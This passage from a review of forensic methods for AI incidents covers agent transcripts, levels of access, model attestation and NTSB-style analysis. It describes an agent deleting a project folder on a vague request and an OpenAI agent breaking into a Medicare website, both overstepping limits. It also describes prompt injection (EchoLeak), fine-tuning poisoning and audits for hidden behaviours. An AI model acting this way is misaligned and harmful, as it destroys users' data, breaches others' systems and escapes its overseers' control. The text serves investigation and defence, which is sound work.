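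Almost everything specific to the agent turned out to be in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Gruber and Hilgert sorted the artifacts into five groups:

- **Reasoning and cognition:** the reasoning traces that the provider returned with the model's answers.
- **Identity and configuration:** the choice of model, the permissions, the files that describe the agent's persona, and backup copies of earlier settings.
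- **Knowledge and recall:** the agent's memory, which consists mainly of plain text files, including a dated file of notes for each day it was told to remember something.
- **Communication:** messages, attachments and the settings for each chat app.
- **Actions and effects:** tool calls and their results, scheduled jobs and their run histories, and records of any helper agents it started.

The session transcript is the most valuable file because it contains evidence from several of these groups. OpenClaw keeps one for each session and writes each message on its own line. The model's messages include its reasoning traces and tool calls, and the result of each call follows as a separate message. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only adds "deleted" and the time to the file's name, so an examiner can still read the transcript.

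The examiner can also find out what the agent was allowed to do on a particular day by checking the settings in the latest backup from before that day. This method is approximate, but drone examiners rarely have anything as convenient.

According to its documentation page *Logging*, OpenClaw tries to mask passwords, card numbers and similar secrets before it writes logs or transcripts. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that even a perfect image of the disk may lack a card number that the agent typed into a website.

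Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, had similar success with simpler software: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, which let people run language models offline on their own computers. Murtuza recovered users' prompts as readable text, along with logs of which models they had used. LM Studio and Ollama keep their files in predictable folders, but llama.cpp has no standard location, so an examiner has to find where the user put it. Drone examiners have a similar but more severe problem with incompatible formats.

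Both studies used favourable conditions. Murtuza assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the disk, and Gruber and Hilgert left out working memory and network traffic and used a single operating system. More importantly, both examined software on a machine that the examiner could copy in full. The studies are therefore strong evidence that the procedure works for the architects' server, but much weaker evidence that it works for an assistant that a bank runs through another company's data centre.

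Gruber and Hilgert also compared their five groups with two earlier studies. Everything that Dragonas and colleagues had found in the ChatGPT mobile app fitted the groups, as did everything that Walker and colleagues had found in AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building teams of agents. But Walker and colleagues' inventory had nothing under reasoning or actions, partly because they had not been looking for those kinds of evidence and partly because AutoGen's developers had dropped its built-in logging. Investigators may therefore find no evidence in a familiar place because a developer chose not to record any there.

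Gruber and Hilgert would have reservations about this view, because they conclude that investigators can't treat agents like traditional software, partly because the same request, repeated under the same conditions, could leave different traces. Their methods and results, however, support the view more strongly than their conclusion does.

### Tracing the missing drawings to a message

The records Gruber and Hilgert describe are detailed enough to investigate the missing drawings. Suppose the architects' agent is OpenClaw, the partners reach it through Telegram, and the responder has copied the disk without restarting anything.

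The examiner starts from the damage and searches the transcripts for the name of the harbour folder. One line contains a call to the tool that runs commands on the server. The line includes the full command, which deletes the folder, and a unique identifier for the call. A later line with the same identifier records that the command ran at 09:14 and finished without an error.

The runtime log, which is less than a day old, has its own entries for the start and end of that call. The examiner checks them because a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may mean someone has edited the transcript.

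Each line of the transcript also identifies the line it follows, so the examiner can work backwards from the command. In the reasoning trace just before it, the agent wrote that the disk was almost full, that the harbour project was finished and that its drawings took up the most space. The trace follows a message sent at 09:12 asking the agent to clear out anything the practice no longer needed. OpenClaw stored the message with a Telegram header containing the sender's display name, username, account number and the time. The message came from the older partner's account.

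Other explanations are still possible. The agent might have been carrying out a scheduled job, so the examiner checks the run histories and finds no run that morning. It might also have been a helper agent, whose transcript would be easy to misread because it labels the main agent's instructions as messages from a user. The session index shows that this was an ordinary conversation.

The examiner then looks for evidence from outside the agent. AgentDFIR has a useful scale for grading the evidence. If the only evidence were the agent's statement to the partner that it had deleted the folder, the deletion would count as "reported", since a model's output can describe an action that never happened. The tool call raises it to "observed". The server's file records, which show the folder disappearing at 09:14, raise it to "corroborated". The partner's phone should also have a copy of the message.

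Gruber and Hilgert suggest classing each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent on its own, or indeterminate. The deletion belongs in the second class. The examiner can report who sent the request, what it asked for, which command ran two minutes later and that it succeeded. The examiner may also be able to confirm that the partner had no chance to object, because with some models OpenClaw shows the user only the final answer, not the reasoning or tool calls.

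This evidence is about as good as that from the towpath crash, and in one respect better, because it includes a written account of why the agent acted, which a drone's log doesn't. That account may be only the provider's summary of the model's reasoning, and even a full trace may leave out what influenced the decision. For example, a note in the agent's memory might have described the harbour project as closed. The examiner can find the note, but OpenClaw doesn't save the context window, so it may be impossible to confirm that the note was in the model's context at 09:14.

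### Which questions existing methods can answer

The OpenClaw findings are little help to an investigator who faces a different system and doesn't know what to look for. Staeves and colleagues tried to write a checklist for any AI system, which they call the Forensic AI Life Cycle, or FALC. They took the steps in 20 existing models of AI development and regrouped them by the kind of evidence that each leaves behind. They then read the literature on each step and added artifacts until at least three further publications gave them nothing new. The result has seven stages:

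- **Governance and quality assurance:** policies, design documents, audits, test results, monitoring, backups and version histories.
- **Data acquisition:** the raw data, access logs, and negotiations with and payments to data sellers.
- **Data preparation:** the cleaned and half-cleaned data, the software that processed them, and traces of the people who labelled them.
- **Model development:** the finished model, earlier versions saved during training, training settings and code.
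- **Model integration:** the software around the model, such as prompt templates, input checks and output filters.
- **Deployment:** the packaged software, hosting agreements, and the settings that connect it to other services.
- **Use:** inputs, outputs, reasoning traces, tool calls, logs, retrieval stores and billing records.

Staeves and colleagues gave the stages no fixed order so that investigators would not assume that only the stage where a crime took place matters. For example, if somebody swaps a model during deployment, an old test result may show when its behaviour changed. They also point out that billing records may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot access the model.

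Next, they collected examples of crimes from each stage, worked out what an investigator would need to ask about them, and matched the questions with the artifacts that might help. They rated each match on whether existing methods can obtain the artifacts and whether they can analyse them. Obtaining them looks easy. Of the 20 rows in their table, 16 need only established techniques, three need adapted ones, and for one the rating doesn't apply because the investigator would already have the artifacts. The ratings for analysis are much less encouraging:

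| What analysis requires | Questions |
|---|---|
| Established methods | Who was accountable? When did abnormal behaviour begin? Where did the training data come from? Did somebody replace the model during deployment? What did the user do and intend? What did the AI system do? |
| Adapted methods | What state were the data in on arrival? How did the data change during preparation? Which systems was the software meant to run on? |
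| New methods | How would the data affect the model? Did somebody change the training settings, and with what effect? What is the model for, and what can it do? What is the deployed software for? Has the model memorised particular content? Is it stolen? What does it do inside a piece of malware? Is this image or recording a deepfake? Which user input led to which action? |

They rate the question of how to track changes to training data twice. It needs adapted methods if the investigator has the data and the processing software, but new methods if another AI system made the changes.

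The counts don't measure the share of real cases that investigators can solve. Staeves and colleagues chose the crimes as illustrations, concede that the ratings involve judgement, and have tried FALC on only one investigation, using the public files on a crash of an Uber self-driving car. "Obtainable" also means only that getting an artifact is technically possible, not that the investigator will have permission. They acknowledge that access depends on who holds the artifact.

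Staeves and colleagues conclude that the investigative stages around the model are largely tractable, while the hardest questions concern the model itself. This is the main reply to the view that the procedure carries over. Existing methods can recover documents, deployment records and tool calls, and can read most of them. They can't reliably show why a model has a certain property, or whether somebody put it there on purpose. Researchers have techniques for explaining a model's outputs, but nobody has evaluated the value of these techniques as evidence, and their margin of error is unknown.

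The last question in the table is about what caused an action. It does not contradict the harbour example, in which the examiner linked the command to the partner's message only by showing that it came later in the same conversation. Staeves and colleagues want to know what made the system act, because they think only that link lets a court attribute a malicious action to a person. If the partner had written "delete the harbour folder", the distinction would hardly matter. But suppose the agent had also opened an email that morning with a hidden instruction to delete old drawings. The transcript would then contain two possible causes, and their order would not show which one the model had acted on.

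A supporter of the view could answer that drone logs have the same weakness. The records from the towpath showed that the aircraft had lost its satellite signal but not why, and nobody concluded from this that the procedure had failed. That is a fair answer about collecting evidence, but the drone examiner could have an engineer test the receiver for faults, and an AI examiner has no equally dependable test for the model. For now, Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to begin with audits, version histories and other ordinary documents, and often to leave the model until last.

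## The view that the procedure must be rebuilt around what an investigator can reach

The examiner who traced the missing drawings could copy the architects' whole server, but most people who investigate an AI incident probably don't have that much access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators should first establish what they can access, because this limits what they can collect, preserve and conclude, and how well they can defend their conclusions.

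Proponents of this view compare AI systems with a seized disk, which an investigator can keep and examine again later. An investigator can do nearly the same with a seized drone. The towpath officers had the aircraft, the controller and the tablet within minutes, and any other police force would have had the same. With an AI system on a provider's servers, two equally competent investigators may start with entirely different evidence because one works for the provider and the other for a regulator.

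Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the existing forensic standards a useful foundation that needs extending for AI, so "rebuilt" slightly overstates their proposal. They keep four familiar phases (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting). The main change is that each phase has a different version for each level of access an investigator might have.

### Three levels of access

White-box access means having the model's internals and their history, including the weights, the checkpoints (copies saved during training), the training settings and the training data. The company that developed the model typically has this access.

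An investigator with grey-box access can read the deployment's logs, prompts, retrieval store, tool calls and settings, but does not have the model. The typical investigator with this access is a company that deploys somebody else's model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think this is the most common position in practice, and the one from which people most often first notice an incident.

Black-box access means having only the inputs, the outputs and whatever else an outsider can observe, such as response times. A regulator or an outside response team typically starts with this access and needs help from whoever holds the model to get more.

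The levels depend on what evidence someone can get, not on their role, because the same company may have different access in different incidents. For example, a bank that runs an openly released model on its own servers has the weights, but probably not the training data. The table summarizes what Dehghantanha and Homayoun think each level allows.

| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
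| Collection | Weights, checkpoints, training data and settings, as well as logs | Logs, prompts, retrieval store, tool calls and settings | Inputs, outputs and timing; anything else on request |
| Preservation | Hash and sign the weights and data; record where the model came from | Copy the retrieval store, logs and settings before they change | Keep transcripts, times and the version name the provider reports |
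| Analysis | Trace behaviour to training examples; compare weights with a known good copy; look for backdoors | Match up the logs; work out how a bad instruction or document got in; rerun the parts within reach | Probe the system with test inputs; study a surrogate |
| Reporting | A causal account that others can reproduce | A partial reconstruction with probable causes | Findings about behaviour, with low confidence |

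A surrogate is a model that an investigator builds to imitate one whose internals they can't access. Researchers have no principled way to judge how far a finding about the surrogate holds for the original, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun's table lists this as a gap. Most of the other gaps it lists are also in the black-box column. Providers have no standard way to disclose evidence, investigators can't verify which version of a model they are examining, and courts and regulators have no agreed standard for findings this uncertain.

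Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat system type as a secondary consideration, rather than organising the work into separate procedures for, say, chatbots and credit-scoring models, because type determines which artifacts exist but not who can get them. That seems right for hosted systems, where two investigators of the same chatbot may have almost no evidence in common.

### What disappears first

The usual order of volatility follows a computer's storage, from the processor to archive tapes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems that instead follows the stages of running and training a model. It starts with accelerator memory, the working memory of the specialised chips that do the model's calculations.

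| Layer, from most to least volatile | Can an investigator recover it after the event? |
|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | Hardly ever, unless somebody installed recording tools beforehand |
| 2. The assembled context window | Only if the serving software logged or intercepted it |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if somebody was already capturing them |
| 4. Ordinary memory of the server, including the agent software's running state | In principle, by copying the memory, but existing tools read AI software poorly |
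| 5. Serving logs | Usually, if logging was on |
| 6. Retrieval store | Yes, but only as it stands on the day of the copy |
| 7. Saved agent traces and agent memory | Yes, if the agent's software kept them |
| 8. Checkpoints and weights | Yes, for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and the record of how the model was made | Yes, but usually only for the developer |

The rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if the durable evidence is more valuable. This is less useful to a responder than the older list. An officer with a running laptop can still save its memory, but the context window and the traffic behind a bad answer are normally gone before anyone knows there is a problem. The top of the list is therefore better advice for the people who set up the system, since they decide whether to log the context window.

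Some of the ranking is also debatable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun don't explain why agent memory should outlast the retrieval store, even though an agent may rewrite its notes every day. Retention settings can matter more than the layer, as with OpenClaw, which deletes old logs when it restarts. Weights last only as long as the provider keeps the old version. A responder with one hour might do better to ask the provider to keep the model than to copy server memory that no tool can read properly.

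Even data in accelerator memory may last longer than its place on the list suggests. As a model processes its input, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count this cache among the most volatile evidence. But the cache gets very large with long inputs, and operators can move it to ordinary memory or solid-state disks. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) measures how quickly servers can reload it from each.

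*Shadow in the Cache* (2025) treats such stored caches as a privacy risk. Each entry corresponds to one token of the user's input, so someone with both the cache and the weights may be able to reconstruct the prompt. The assumed attacker is the company running the service, which could presumably use the same method to help an investigator recover an unlogged context window if it acted before the cache expired. A customer or regulator could not do this alone.

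The order leads to the paper's central claim, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the "volatility reachability inversion". Investigators can get the evidence that vanishes fastest only if somebody arranged to record it before the incident. The provider usually holds the evidence that lasts, which is often the most useful for finding the cause. The people first harmed may therefore have neither. A drone's flight log, by contrast, is durable, revealing, and often on a device that the police can pick up.

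How far the claim holds depends on what went wrong. Training data is the best evidence if somebody tampered with the training. If a hidden instruction in an email caused the incident, the email and the context window are the best evidence, and the provider's training records would add little. In the case of the missing drawings, almost everything that mattered was on the architects' own server.

### The assistant that recommended a fraudulent product

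Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through their invented case of the financial advisory firm from three positions. They list five possible reasons why the assistant steered clients towards the fraudulent product and triggered the unauthorised transaction:

- Somebody poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job.
- Somebody corrupted an entry in the retrieval store.
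- The assistant read text containing hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.
- A model update changed its behaviour.
- The software that authorises transactions had a weakness.

They also want investigators to consider that nobody attacked anything and a model that was working as built gave harmful advice.

The firm has grey-box access. It collects the serving logs, prompts, client conversations, tool calls and records of the policy checks, freezes the retrieval store, and hashes what it exports. It finds that the suspicious retrieval entry alone doesn't reproduce the steering, and that the policy checks ran as configured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give this medium confidence. The firm can defend its account of how the assistant was deployed and what it did, but can't say whether the model itself was at fault.

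The provider has white-box access. It copies and signs the weights and the fine-tuning data, then uses training data attribution methods, which estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. These methods link the steering to poisoned examples, and the provider reports poisoning as the cause with high confidence.

The regulator starts with black-box access. It has the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over, and it can preserve the transcripts and the version names in them. It then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Using a surrogate, it can show a pattern of harmful advice, but it can't tell whether the pattern came from the model or from the text fed into it, so it has low confidence in its conclusion about the cause.

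Finally, the firm files an incident report that combines its own findings with the provider's. It assigns high confidence to the poisoned fine-tuning and medium confidence to the route through the deployment. It assigns low confidence to the behaviour seen from outside, because the model has since changed.

The example shows clearly why three honest investigators might disagree, but some of its grades are hard to accept. The low grade for observed behaviour confuses what the assistant did with why it did it. If the regulator has authentic transcripts of forty conversations in which the assistant recommended the product, it can be very sure that the assistant recommended it. The later update affects only the regulator's ability to test why. An investigator would do better to grade each claim on the evidence for it than to give every claim from outside the same low mark.

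The provider's high grade seems too generous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that attribution methods are often approximate in large models, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce, and that investigators should treat the results as indicators, not proof. Staeves and colleagues also count how training data affects a model among the questions that still need new methods.

The provider has the most evidence, but it is not an independent witness because it is a party to the dispute and has a great deal to lose. In the example, it blames its own fine-tuning data, which makes the finding easier to believe. If it had blamed the firm's retrieval store instead, the firm would have had no way to check the model.

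The poisoned examples explain the steering but not why the transaction went through. The policy checks meant to stop unauthorised transactions ran as configured and didn't stop it. They were probably too weak or checked the wrong thing. The firm could find that out from its own records, without access to the model, and would need to fix the checks whatever the provider found.

### Whether more access gives better answers

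The matrix is based on the assumption that confidence falls steadily from white-box to black-box. *AuditBench* (2026) tested a similar assumption in alignment auditing, the search for unwanted goals or behaviours in a model. It gave AI agents various tools for finding 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models. Black-box tools with supporting software to organise the agents' work did best overall. White-box tools helped with some models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents to use without several rounds of filtering.

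More access therefore doesn't always produce a better answer, at least for an AI investigator with current tools. But this result doesn't refute the matrix, because *AuditBench* tested whether an auditor could discover a tendency, while a forensic investigator has to explain a particular past event. Even if the investigator finds that a model favours a certain product, the model may have recommended it to a client for some other reason.

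Black-box methods may also depend on how much a model reveals in its answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an experiment on models deliberately given a bias. An auditing agent had 15 turns to question each model and identify the bias. Its success with black-box methods correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily the model put the bias into words. An outside investigator might therefore find the bias more easily in an assistant that openly praises the fraudulent product than in one that only omits the alternatives.

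Unlike the regulator, the auditors in both experiments could question the model they were investigating. The regulator may be hampered less by not seeing the weights than by the model no longer being available to question.

### Proving which model answered

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing capability "model version attestation", meaning a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, settings, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it. Without this link, an outside investigator has to assume that the model they are testing is the one that caused the harm.

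A version name in a log isn't enough to establish which model a firm used. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, suggests in *GenAI*, its guidance for 2026, that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. A regulator who could read those records would have much closer to grey-box than to black-box access. But a firm can record only the version name the provider gives it, and can't tell whether that name is accurate.

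*FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money by serving something other than the advertised model without the customer noticing. The provider could use a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights less precisely, shorten the context window or reuse a cached answer to a similar question. *FlashProve-Next* aims to attach to each response a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer, without learning the model's weights or structure.

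*AEX* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme in which the service would hash and sign each request together with its response, so that a customer could later prove which answer belonged to which request. That would settle an argument about whether somebody had edited a transcript, but it would not show which weights produced the answer.

*From Models to Services* (2026) reviews several more schemes. One, zkLLM, produces a mathematical proof that a model ran correctly. It handles models of up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes, which would be far too slow to use on every message at a busy advisory firm. Another, TOPLOC, stores compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations. A checker can use them to detect a change in the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, while ignoring small variations in the calculations between computers.

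These schemes all need the provider to start cooperating before the incident, so they have the same weakness as logging. *From Models to Services* identifies only one method that a customer can run alone. Model equality testing compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from a reference copy of the model to see whether both could have come from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it typically had a 77% chance of detecting a distortion.

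For a closed model, the customer has no reference copy and can only compare the service with its earlier answers. If the advisory firm had asked the assistant the same questions about investment products every week and kept the answers, it might have found out when the assistant's advice changed. The saved answers would show the provider which weeks to look at, but wouldn't identify the version or the cause.

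None of these proposals provides everything in the definition. A fingerprint of the prompt covers the retrieved passages that reached the model, but not the rest of the retrieval store, which may have contained a better document that the software failed to pick. Attestation could prove to the regulator that version 4 gave the advice and that only version 5 is still running, but it doesn't preserve anything, so the regulator could test version 4 only if somebody had kept it.

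### Partial access in real cases

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a starting point and say nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations. They also say the levels of access are idealised, because real access is often patchy. Access was even messier in a recent incident in Australia.

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. The agent was not a product, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in the company's internal training and evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company had asked the agent to research medical spending. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.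 The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's security team didn't see it until the next day.

Services Australia had no access to the agent, which would make it a black-box investigator, but its staff could directly examine the server that the agent broke into. They confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed. This showed that a break-in was possible, but not what the intruder took. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered to supply supporting evidence. The agency would need server logs going back to June to test that statement independently.

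White, grey and black describe how much of the AI system an investigator can see, but evidence of what an agent did is often in other people's systems. The agency may be better placed than OpenAI to establish the damage, while OpenAI may be more able to explain why the agent went there. An order of volatility only helps investigators who know that an incident has happened, and for nearly twelve weeks OpenAI did not warn the agency that there was anything to preserve.

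### A difference of kind or of degree

Drone investigators face many of the same limits on access. The aircraft may be at the bottom of a lake, its storage may be encrypted, or the police may have found only the controller. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) adds that people who build their own drones can switch off logging. An examiner can still estimate the drone's range from its battery and propellers, which is effectively a black-box finding. When the logs are in the manufacturer's cloud service, the police depend on a company, as they would when investigating a chatbot.

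For evidence that the deployer holds, AI and drone investigations differ only in degree. A firm with no logs is in much the same position as a police force that has not recovered the drone. Drone examiners could also adopt the practice of stating their level of access at the top of a report, since a conclusion drawn from the controller alone deserves less trust than one drawn from both the controller and the drone.

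A hosted model differs in kind from an encrypted drone, for two reasons. First, an examiner can try to get into the drone by reading a chip or exploiting a flaw, and can practise on another drone of the same model. An outside investigator has no comparable lawful way to extract a provider's weights, and can only ask for them or find somebody with the power to demand them. Second, a drone in an evidence store stays as it was, but a provider may replace a hosted model the day after an incident as part of its normal business, and anyone who queries the service afterwards will be examining a different model.

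Both reasons depend on another company hosting the model, so neither applies fully to every AI system. If the advisory firm had run an openly released model on its own machines, it could have kept the exact weights, given the regulator a copy and tested the model for as long as it liked. It would still have lacked the original training data, but nobody could have changed the model in the meantime.

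## The view that accident investigation is the better model

The examiner in the towpath case could report that the pilot hadn't touched the sticks until the last second, and leave others to decide whether he was careless. An accident investigator would also ask why losing the satellite signal let the aircraft drift towards people, whether other owners of the same model had reported the same problem, and whether the app could have warned the pilot before take-off. The answers might prevent another collision, even if they didn't help anyone prosecute him.

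On this view, people who investigate AI incidents should learn more from transport safety boards than from police laboratories. They should look for every contributing condition that somebody could change. They would still need forensic methods, because safety boards also have to copy and check data, but they wouldn't stop once they knew who did what. The older partner's vague message explains why the architects' drawings disappeared, but not why an agent could delete a client's folder without asking anyone. Unless somebody changes that, the practice may lose more drawings.

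### How the NTSB works

The best-known safety board is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because, as Airways explains in *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, an investigation may have to examine the regulators themselves. Five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). The Board can recommend changes but can't order anyone to make them.

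The NTSB can't employ an expert on every aircraft and car, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved, which it calls parties. NTSB's *The Party System* bars anyone in a legal or litigation role from taking part and requires all party representatives to report to the NTSB. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy but have no role in the analysis. They may submit their own proposed findings, which the NTSB publishes with the factual reports in a public file called the docket. The NTSB can also hold a public hearing, where witnesses testify under oath.

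The U.S. Code prohibits the use of any part of the Board's reports as evidence in a civil action for damages. The same section, *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*, also restricts what litigants can obtain from onboard recorders. A company therefore has one less reason to withhold information from investigators, since its opponents can't use the Board's conclusions against it in such a case.

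The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) applies the ban only to the report that contains the Board's determinations, such as the probable cause. The investigators' factual reports are separate documents, so a claimant may still be able to use those. Litigants can misjudge this boundary, though. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case about a helicopter company in which one side argued that facts from an NTSB investigation were admissible. The court struck out the Board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

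### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. A vehicle operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact from the car's data.

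| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman. The software labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object. The software treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | The label changes to vehicle, still stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | The label stays the same, and the software predicts that the "vehicle" will carry on along the next lane |
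| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The label changes to bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | The software predicts that the bicycle will carry on along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | The label changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The label changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path. It is too late to steer around it, and a one-second pause begins |
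| 0.2 | 40 | The pause ends. The software plans a gentle slowdown and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the wheel, which disengages the software |

The sensors worked, and the car detected the woman in time to stop. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was moving across the road. It also couldn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

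Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. If hard braking would only soften the impact, the software slowed the car gently and relied on the operator to intervene.

A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that Uber's operators used to report problems. The tablet's data showed she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Tempe police obtained records from video-streaming companies, and these showed that her account was playing a television program for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman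 and start to react in time.

The evidence showed a distracted driver and a false account that two independent records contradicted. An investigator looking for a culprit could have stopped there, but the NTSB went on to examine how Uber ran its tests.

### What the company's records added

Uber banned operators from using phones, and NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* mentions posters about the ban near the drivers' lounge. But the company had evidence that the ban wasn't working. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video from the cars and caught 18 operators breaking the rule. It fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. It checked the videos infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people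 tend to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works, which is called automation complacency.

Until the previous autumn, each car had carried a second employee, who noted unusual events and could also watch the road. Uber removed that person after it introduced the tablet, which let it operate more cars. The division had a technical safety team, but no formal safety plan and no manager responsible for the safety of its operations.

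Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't handle commands from both. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

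The training programme may be the most revealing record. The test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber taught its operators to watch for such people, so it was preparing its staff for a hazard that its software design had left out. Only the company's records could show that Uber should have anticipated the woman's crossing, because the car's data could show only that the software didn't account for it.

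The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes, along with the woman's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. That order is open to criticism because, although the Board doesn't assign blame, a reader who stops at the probable cause will blame the operator. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the Board's aviation work, had already recommended a fuller statement of causes.

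The Board addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: the federal vehicle regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle agencies, and Uber. For example, it recommended that companies explain how they will manage inattentive operators before a state lets them test. Uber had already acted on much of what investigators told it. When it resumed testing in December 2018, eleven months before the Board adopted its report, it had put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's braking switched on, and changed the software to retain an object's previous locations.

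### The evidence in the docket

Staeves and colleagues tested their FALC checklist on this investigation. The docket has 44 items, in which they identified 30 AI-related artifacts:

| Kind of evidence | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| Policies and procedures, such as the phone ban and operator training | 20 |
| Technical descriptions, such as how the software classified objects | 3 |
| Audits after the crash | 2 |
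| The crash history of Uber's test cars | 1 |
| Data recorded while the car was driving | 4 |

Of the 30 artifacts, 26 came from the company's management and documentation and four from the running system. The count exaggerates the difference, because the seat-belt policy counts as one artifact and so does all the captured video and sensor data. Staeves and colleagues also concede that some of the artifacts are only loosely connected with AI. Without the four items of driving data, nobody would have known about the changing labels or the pause. But an investigator who had collected only the car's data would have missed most of the evidence behind the Board's one recommendation to Uber, which was to finish setting up a safety management system.

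None of the 30 artifacts comes from when developers gather training data and build the model. The NTSB explained the crash without that kind of evidence. It concluded that the software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB expected a test system to make mistakes and asked why nothing else had caught this one, so it didn't need to work out how training had produced each wrong label. This approach is a large advantage for anyone investigating AI, because existing forensic methods can't reliably trace a model's behaviour back to its training.

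### A framework for agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to agents. They borrow from the study of human error in aviation, which traces an accident back through a chain of causes, and they divide the causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are the same wherever somebody uses the agent. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
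- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion: an ambiguous task, a tool that fails or gives the agent too much power, or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in how the agent carried out the task. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or make a good choice and carry it out wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use the term to sort behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as people do.

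The groups overlap, and the point of sorting causes is to find out who can fix them. For example, a developer can screen what the agent reads, and a deployer can keep it away from untrustworthy websites.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, so this was closer to a near miss than an accident, but safety boards also learn from near misses.

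The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding didn't catch the incoming instructions or the outgoing confidential data. The contextual factor was that Copilot could read an inbox that outsiders could send anything to. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or that it identified the text as malicious and obeyed anyway. In the first case, Microsoft would need to help the model tell such text from user requests, whereas in the second the model could already do so and the fault was that it obeyed. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because Microsoft's public notices leave out the logs and reasoning traces.

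Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include some of the information needed to settle such questions, and want developers and deployers to keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the other components, with times and identifiers |
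| The system | Exact version, public documentation and harmless settings | Training and design documents, a log of changes, and secure access to the same version |
| Tools | What each tool is and what it lets the agent do | What the agent did with it, what it returned, any errors, and its state before and after |

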